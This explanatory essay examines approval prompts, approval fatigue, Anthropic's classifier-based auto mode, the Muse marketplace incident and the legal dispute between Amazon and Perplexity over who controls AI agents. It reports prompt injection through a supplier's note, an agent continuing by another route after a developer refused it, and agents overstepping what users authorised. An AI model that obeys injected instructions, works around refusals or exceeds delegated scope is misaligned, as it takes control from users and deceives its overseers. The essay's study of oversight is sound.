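Suppose the company responds to the Friday payments by adding an approval prompt to its accounting connector. Before the office agent marks an invoice as approved, the finance manager sees the tool's name, the invoice number and two buttons, "Allow" and "Refuse". She reads the prompt carefully and allows the call because she knows the invoice is genuine. On Friday the accounting system pays the invoice, although the prompt contained nothing about the payment run.

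### What one prompt shows

An approval prompt lets a person reliably block a single tool call, which a written instruction in the agent's context can't do. But the prompt usually shows only the call, not the steps that led to it or the effects it will have.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file called report.csv to an auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient but wants to send only summary totals. Earlier in the session, instructions hidden in a supplier's note led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The request to send the file does not show that this happened.

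One experiment tested how much it helps to show people more when they judge an agent's proposed actions. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 actions, half of which broke the user's stated limits.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
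| The exact values the tool would run with | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those values, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the exact values, the user's limits and the history. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per interface the evidence is weak. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the two fuller interfaces. Real users may do worse than these volunteers, because half the requests in the study were unsafe and real users see unsafe requests far less often.

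Prompts to approve computer commands can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

A refusal also covers less than a user may think, because refusing one call doesn't forbid the aim behind it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a developer who refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

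### Approval fatigue

People who face many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An account from March 2026 put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in a hundred is for an action the user should refuse, a perfectly careful user still approves 99% of prompts, compared with 100% for a user who never looks. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

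Many users take steps to avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, almost half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because they were reporting on their own diligence. One interviewee said the requests came to look alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a harness that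 learns a user's preferences from past answers could learn the wrong ones.

Careful review also takes time. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision with their best interface, and at that rate 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. A developer who uses an agent to save time has a good reason not to review each prompt that carefully.

### One dangerous command per session

In the largest direct test of human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that screens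 actions in the user's place.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 commands. Asking a person to check whatever the classifier allows would therefore have added little protection in this test.

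Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If testers who clicked faster were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous command appeared, part of the drop reflects differences between testers.

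The test probably made human review look worse than it is, because the testers had no data of their own to lose and were working on an unfamiliar project. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair test would also report how often people and the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions.

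Independent studies found that people catch more, but still miss a large share. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers using the plainest interface refused 45% of unsafe actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports another simulation, in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to approve each step blocked 60% of the out-of-scope actions. The sessions were short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope. The gap between 14% and 60% suggests that human review depends too heavily on the setting for any single figure to describe it.

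### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to approve an action. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

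In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions by agents working for its own employees. It missed nine of them (17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%). It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a set of proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The finance manager's "clear up" could be misread in the same way.

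Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them. Human approval worked in those cases, and the classifier may have missed some of the actions that employees had caught. Anthropic wrote that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

The classifier caught 83% of the actions in March and 89% of the commands in August, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the August commands were clearly dangerous, while the March actions came from real attempts to help and were harder to judge. Apollo Research's attacks on the classifier with synthetic examples provide better evidence of improvement. The classifier missed 12% of these examples before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

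Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The pipeline may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, which would change the percentages even if both modes were equally safe.

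The evidence is good enough to conclude that the classifier protects better than habitual clicking, but not that it protects better than attentive review. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. Fewer users will do so by default, because interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This default also moves many decisions from the user to the vendor that designs the classifier. Michael and Roesner, who surveyed 21 permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), found that commercial agents tend to offer AI screening as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users can't always control it.

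### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Before auto mode became the default, users were moving away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this among people who had started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one message from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

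One interpretation is that supervision improves with experience, as users learn which work needs attention, stop checking routine steps and step in when something looks wrong. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces Anthropic's own summary, which describes users "intervening only when needed".

The same figures would also appear if supervision declined. Someone who approves each step can object by refusing a prompt, while someone who has switched the prompts off can object only by interrupting. Interruptions would then replace refusals without increasing the total number of objections. Suppose that a turn produces four prompts and a user refuses 3% of them, independently. She objects in

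1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%

of turns, which is more often than experienced users interrupt. The four prompts are an invented figure, but the calculation shows that a rise from 5% to 9% need not mean more oversight.

Users may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as adding a detail. People who stay for 750 sessions are probably those whom the agent has served well. The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may be users adjusting the product to their existing preferences.

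The length of a turn also matters. A user can easily watch a turn of median length, which was about 45 seconds according to jc-aiwiki, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring, so some evidently do both, depending on the task.

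Neither interpretation has decisive support. Given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught, users who switched off the prompts may have given up less protection than it seems. But a count of interruptions doesn't establish that users stopped harmful actions before the effects became irreversible. A study could settle this by recording how many harmful actions users stop in time as they gain experience.

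### "Allow Always"

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can browse, send messages and negotiate for its user. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer came to the building that night, and Robb's account automatically sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" Robb learned of the sale only afterwards. By then, Muse had apologised to the buyer in his name, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

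Robb first said he had approved neither the deal nor the pickup. After going through the logs with Meta, he added that he had allowed Muse to send automatic messages to buyers. Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission, and he had picked "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had entered himself. But he had expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer. Meta said it had found no breach of his privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

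Both understandings of the permission are reasonable. A seller can accept an offer on Marketplace by sending a message, so permission to send messages gave Muse the practical ability to make a deal. Robb thought he had delegated the conversation but not the decision. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* notes that his screenshots don't show why Muse treated the pickup as approved, so any account of how the system applied the permission is partly inference.

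Muse also made an error that had nothing to do with the meaning of "always". It suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had stated. Meta acknowledged the mistake.

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that purchases need approval every time, that users can decide how long permission for other tasks lasts, and that "each yes covers only what you approved". That promise wouldn't have helped Robb, because the dispute was over what he had approved. The purchase rule might not have covered him either, since he was selling. A prompt that named the consequences might have helped, such as "Let Muse accept offers and give buyers your address without asking you?"

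### Approving steps, approving plans and setting limits

Choosing "Always" in an approval prompt turns one answer into a rule for later cases, and Robb chose it before he knew anything about the buyers or their offers. A user can also approve a plan before the work starts, or set limits deliberately rather than by clicking a button in a prompt.

| | Approving steps | Approving a plan | Setting limits in advance |
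|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | One exact action | The intended course of the work | Kinds of action, before any case arises |
| What can slip through | Harm that builds up over several steps | Steps the plan leaves out, or later departures from it | Unwanted actions of an allowed kind |
| How people used it | Rejected 3% of prompts in Claude Code | Rejected 39% of plans in Claude Code | Made 19% of rules decisive in Yan's study |

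The difference between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with plans. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan presents the decisions users already want to make, and approving one plan takes far less time than approving dozens of steps.

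But a user who rejects a plan may just want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch danger. Anthropic's test swapped a dangerous command into a prompt, and a similar test with dangerous plans would be more informative. A plan can also be too vague to help, as when "tidy the ledger" includes voiding entries. Approving a plan controls the work only if the harness checks later actions against it. Further checkpoints can help. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since one early error can force a restart.

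Yan found that people often don't set firm limits in advance, even though doing so should avoid fatigue altogether. In the study, 35 of the 113 participants each wrote four rules before their simulated day, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions to prompts during the day.

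| How permissions worked | Participants | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every step | 34 | 60% | 18.0 |
| A model reviewed each step and referred some to the user | 44 | 54% | 10.0 |
| The user's rules decided | 35 | 40% | 10.9 |

The group with rules blocked the least. The difference from step approval was statistically reliable, but the difference from model review was not after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran in the group with rules, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. Perhaps people who have written rules feel already protected, but the study can't establish why they approved so much.

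In the group with model review, the model referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the user, and participants approved 46% of them anyway. Good detection therefore achieves little if the system leaves the decision to someone inclined to approve. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks the action first and tells the agent to look for another way.

These results come from a simulation in which nobody could lose money or data. "Out of scope" also meant only that an action was outside the assigned tasks, not that the user didn't want it. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would welcome one. The four categories were also broad, so choosing "never" would often have blocked useful actions. For private information, however, "never" would have blocked every out-of-scope action and no required one, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose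 it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor measure of how well users are protected.

A limit that the harness enforces, such as a block on a tool, works even when the user is tired. It suits actions that she can rule out in advance. Plan approval suits choices about purpose and method, and approval prompts suit the few consequential actions that depend on details nobody knows beforehand. The finance manager could block payments, approve a list of ledger entries before the agent voids them, and read each email to a supplier before it goes out. If she also wants a prompt before the agent approves an invoice, the prompt has to show that the accounting system will pay it on Friday, so whoever writes the prompt has to know about the payment run.

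## Who gains control when the user loses it

When a user loses control over an agent, some of that control may pass to parties such as developers, vendors and employers, and some may pass to nobody. For example, a finance manager clicked "Allow" on an approval prompt that left out the Friday payment run. The connector's developer had worded the tool description, the harness vendor had decided which details of a call the prompt displays, and her employer had connected the agent to an accounting system that pays approved invoices automatically. Each of them affected what she could know when she clicked.

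### The parties behind one payment

| Party | What it controls | In the invoice task | What the manager can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and default behaviour | How the model reads "clear up", and whether it asks first | Reword the request, or change model if her employer allows it |
| Harness vendor | The assembled context, compaction, permission rules and prompts | Whether her payment rule survives a long session, and what she sees before she clicks | Change whatever settings the vendor offers |
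| Deployer | Connections and credentials | The agent's use of her own login, which can approve and void invoices | Ask for a narrower login |
| Tool author | Tool descriptions, default values and what a call returns | "Marks an invoice as checked", with no mention of payment | Complain to the author, or do without the tool |
| Platform | Whether agents may enter, and what they may do there | Whether a supplier's web portal lets the agent download a missing invoice | Log in and download it herself |
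| Other agents | The messages and results they send | A supplier's agent answers the question about which invoice is valid | Phone the supplier |

The manager has less recourse against parties further from her company. She can talk to the person who set up the login, but she has probably never heard of the connector's developer.

Some parties in the table influence the outcome without gaining practical control. The connector's developer helped cause the Friday payments, but it never saw the invoices and couldn't have known about this company's payment run. A party gains control only if it can foresee the effect of its choice and could choose differently to get another result. By that standard, nobody controlled the Friday payments. If the developer also sold a payment service, and worded its descriptions so that models would use that service more, it would have gained some of the control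 the manager lost.

A vendor can also control whether a user's own setting has any effect. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a suit against Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the Comet browser. The users who sued allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. If the allegations are true, the setting gave users formal control over their data, but Perplexity kept practical control.

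### Tool descriptions that attract the model

When two tools can do the same job, the model has little except their descriptions to guide its choice, and the tools' developers write those descriptions. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested how much the wording matters by offering a model two versions of the same tool, identical except for an edit to one description, and counting the correct calls to each.

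One edit added a sentence to a tool's description claiming that over 10,000 users worldwide trusted the tool. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then correctly used the edited version in 56.8% of cases and the original in 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were nearly equal, at 38.4% and 37.8%. Lengthening a description also led GPT-4.1 to use the edited version about 1.3 times as often as the original, but it had no such effect on Qwen. With the most effective edits, both models used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

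GPT-4.1's two percentages add up to more than 100 because it sometimes called both versions. It completed 78.9% of the cases correctly. If that figure counts every case with at least one correct call, GPT-4.1 called both versions in about 23% of the cases. Qwen's two percentages add up to exactly its overall rate of 76.2%, so it apparently never called both. A model that calls both versions also sends the user's data to both authors.

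The two versions worked identically, so the wording did not affect the quality of the result, and the experiment measured which version the model chose. That choice matters most when the tools belong to competitors, such as two services that match payments to invoices, because it determines which company gets the business. A tool author who knows that wording affects the choice can steer it, and so has control in the sense above. The author can do this without making false claims about what the tool does or having access to the manager's systems.

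The tested models are old now, and their successors may react differently. But the difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen is itself a problem for a deployer, because switching models could move work from one service to another without anyone at the company deciding it. The deployer can prevent this by connecting only one tool for each job, or by rewriting the tool descriptions in the same neutral style. Either step takes the choice back from the tool author, but the deployer then has to compare the services itself.

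### Amazon against Perplexity

A platform can refuse an agent altogether. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The courts call this agent the Assistant. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic with a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

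Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at its advertising.

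In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, the user's permission was not enough. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later. The court threw the order out on 4 August.

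The appeal depended on how the Assistant works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the steps:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests the next page from Amazon.

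Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as referring to a person. They held that the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced", and that the user accesses Amazon's computers with its help. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

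The judges had only partial guidance from earlier cases. Ropes & Gray note that in one, the court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's website, but mostly discussed authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. In another, a court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but neither company's servers contacted the platform's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the two comparisons.

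Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

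Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had dismissed parts of the suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon, so a version of the Assistant that connects to Amazon differently could lead to a different result. No court has yet decided the case as a whole.

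### Is the user's permission enough?

The appeals court ruled that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it never had to decide whether a shopper's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. It also said that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. For now, then, a vendor probably doesn't break anti-hacking law in the western states by offering an agent that runs in the user's own browser, but Amazon can still forbid its customers to use one.

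Amazon can also block any agent it recognises. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon out. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Muse needed the shoppers' permission, but that was not enough to let it shop there.

Amazon argues that it should have the final say. Its spokesperson said that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Constantin notes that Meta had already denied part of this when it launched Muse, saying that the agent can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. If Amazon is right about the login details, shoppers who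 give Muse permission may not understand what they are allowing it to do.

The argument for the shopper is that she has already chosen who should act for her. The appeals court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees merit on both sides. Website operators need the power to refuse access to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need. If many websites set their own conditions, ordinary users could also unknowingly break a contract.

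Amazon's refusal serves its business as well as its customers' security. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can complete purchases for customers. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that outside agents could reduce how many people see Amazon's ads. Amazon says that US customers who use its assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This doesn't show that the assistant increases spending, since heavy buyers may be more likely to use it, but it helps explain why Amazon wants to supply the agent.

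Meta isn't a neutral representative of the shopper either, because it has partnerships with Walmart, Best Buy and the e-commerce company Shopify. A shopper who switches from Amazon's assistant to Muse exchanges one company's commercial interests for another's. Being able to choose gives her some control if she can tell whose interests influence the results.

### Steering and answering

The party whose choices determine what an agent does is often not the party that has to repair the damage, pay for it or take the blame. Suppose a shopper asks Perplexity's Comet to order four toner cartridges, and it orders forty. Perplexity's servers sent the instructions for each click, and Amazon designed the page with the quantity box. The shopper only stated a goal, but the charge goes to her card, and under the anti-hacking law she is the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

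The judges ruled on the meaning of "access" and didn't claim that the user steers each step. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, including under tort law, which covers compensation for harm. Goldman suggests that a software provider that does enough to assist its users could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. Until courts define that line, neither the shopper nor Perplexity can be sure who would pay for the other 36 cartridges.

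It can be reasonable to hold someone responsible for an action they didn't control. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even when they didn't order it. If the office agent sends a supplier a false statement, the supplier needs somebody to turn to, and the company is easier to find than a model developer. The company also chose to use the agent, and it can insure against the agent's mistakes or seek compensation from the vendor. This arrangement becomes unfair when the party held responsible could not have prevented the harm and passes none of the cost on to those who could.

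Tang and Saadé conclude that agency, product liability and contract law give only partial guidance on harm caused by AI agents acting under delegated authority. The office agent can use the manager's authority, but it can't owe her a duty or compensate her.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had only limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, though in a car it protects the people inside rather than the machine.

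One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to take control in confusing conditions. The pilots then stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that accounts focusing on the pilots' errors neglected how automation had left them to take over suddenly, with little recent practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

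In an office, the obvious person to blame is the user who clicked "approve". Whether blaming her would be fair depends on what she could have known and done at that moment.

| Who clicked | What they could have known | Would blaming them be misplaced? |
|---|---|---|
| The finance manager, who allowed an invoice approval | That the invoice was genuine, but not that approval would lead to payment | Yes |
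| Robb, who gave Muse permanent permission to message buyers | That messages would go out automatically, but perhaps not that one could close a sale | Largely |
| A tester who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment | That the command was dangerous, if they had read it among dozens of harmless ones | Partly |
| A user who allows a payment after reading a prompt with its amount and recipient | Everything that mattered | No |

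The third case is the hardest. Each tester could have read the command, but 86% approved it. When so many people make the same error, replacing one user with another will hardly help, and the designer of the prompt can predict the failure better than any single user can avoid it. That shifts much of the responsibility to the designer, but the tester's click still matters because the tester had the last chance to stop the command, a kind of control the designer lacked.

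The incidents at Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw are a rough test of whether blame really falls on users. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion. Crane blamed his suppliers, and Railway pointed to the token he had created. Yue blamed herself, although she had told the agent to wait and to stop. So vendors don't always escape blame. But all three users had large audiences, and their cases became known because they could publish their own accounts. The finance manager would have an audit trail with her name on it and probably no audience for her account. These cases therefore can't establish how often ordinary users take the blame.

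People can also use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse users too much. A user who switches off every permission check to save time has made a choice, and benefits when the agent works faster. A fair rule would hold her responsible for the effects that the prompt or setting clearly described. The designer would be responsible for effects that it could have described but didn't, and for designs that it expects most people to click through without reading.

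Amazon's notice to Muse users fails this rule. It tells customers that they are breaching conditions they agreed to, but Amazon mainly objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, which only Meta can change. Amazon has sued a vendor rather than shoppers, so it has so far blamed users only in the notice. Goldman still asks where the August ruling leaves users, because a court that treats them as the ones who access Amazon's computers may also expose them to Amazon's claims.

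### What the EU AI Act assigns

The European Union's AI Act divides most duties between providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system has to design it so that people can understand its limits, stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically. Its deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

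None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to the companies that build on their models.

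The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk even after these dates, because sorting a company's own invoices isn't on the list. Its deployer would then have no duty under these provisions to train the finance manager in oversight or give her the authority to stop the agent. If the company later told the same agent to rank job applicants, the use would be high-risk, and the company could take on the duties of a provider, including responsibility for the design of a system it hadn't built. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate in such a case unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. A vendor can therefore avoid much of this duty with a clause in its terms.

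The Act also gives tool authors few duties. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and help it will give. Authors who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, as many connector authors do, are exempt from this requirement. A deployer must appoint someone competent to oversee a high-risk system, but the Act does not limit how many approval prompts that person may have to answer in an hour.

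### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, for example by restricting its tools and access. It also asks them to make people meaningfully accountable for the agent, put technical controls in place, and give end users the information and training they need to use it responsibly. Because people may trust an agent too much when it has performed well before, the framework treats an approval step as something to design and check.

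The framework covers the invoice agent, which the European high-risk rules probably don't. But it is voluntary and relies on organisations to settle responsibilities with their vendors. A bank may be able to negotiate over who is responsible for a faulty tool description, but the finance manager's company would more likely have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the agent. The framework also gives the supplier who receives a false email no claim against anyone.

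*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, begins with how far a deployer's authority extends. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to the rules that interacting agents can be assumed to share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | An invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The office agent hands the mail search to a sub-agent |
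| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Buyers' and suppliers' agents settle queries in a common marketplace |
| Open environments | No central authority | The office agent emails a supplier's agent it has never dealt with |

The company deploying the agents has less control in each successive tier. In the first, it can change or stop any agent involved. In the second, it can't act alone against a supplier's agent, and the companies' interests may conflict. In the third, it depends on public infrastructure and whatever rules emerge. For each risk it examines, the Australian report identifies who can act, and where nobody can, it describes the gap for policymakers.

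Being in a position to act doesn't in itself create a duty to act, and the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The government makes no commitment to follow its analysis. The report also concentrates on failures between agents, so it doesn't cover a single agent that misreads "clear up", or failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. Nor does it directly analyse deals between two consumers' agents. If a buyer's agent had negotiated with Muse over Robb's keyboard, neither side would have had an organisation responsible for deploying its agent in the way an employer is.

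None of the three clearly assigns responsibility for the Friday payments, where every part did what its author intended. The deployer is the best candidate, because only it could have known about both the approval tool and its own payment run. Requiring the deployer to check how its connections interact would give the duty to the party with the relevant knowledge. This argument doesn't cover the model's training or the wording of the harness's prompts, which the deployer can't inspect or change. Holding it responsible for those as well would put it in much the same position as the manager who clicked "Allow".

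### When losing control is an improvement

A user who gives up control to someone more capable may be better protected. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that human testers mostly approved. Railway now delays deletions made through its API, so customers can no longer delete a volume immediately that way, but they all have time to undo a mistake.

These changes don't depend on the user's attention. A vendor can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, whereas thousands of users would each have to learn to recognise it. Requiring users to make every decision themselves would preserve their formal control but make many of them less safe.

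The risk is that a vendor's mistakes also reach all its customers at once. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier had let through. That is poor protection for any one user. But if 60 people faced the same command, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one would refuse is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%,

and that person could warn the others. If nobody sees the command, the first warning may be the damage. A vendor that takes over the decision therefore also needs to take over this work, for example by having people regularly review a sample of what its classifier allowed.

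A transfer of control is easier to defend if the user knows who now makes the decision, the user can take back control, and the new decision-maker has something to lose if it decides wrongly. Auto mode in Claude Code meets the first two conditions for users who understand the setting, since they can still choose to approve actions themselves. It is less clear whether it meets the third, because a vendor mainly risks its reputation, and a bad action may harm the customer far more than the vendor.

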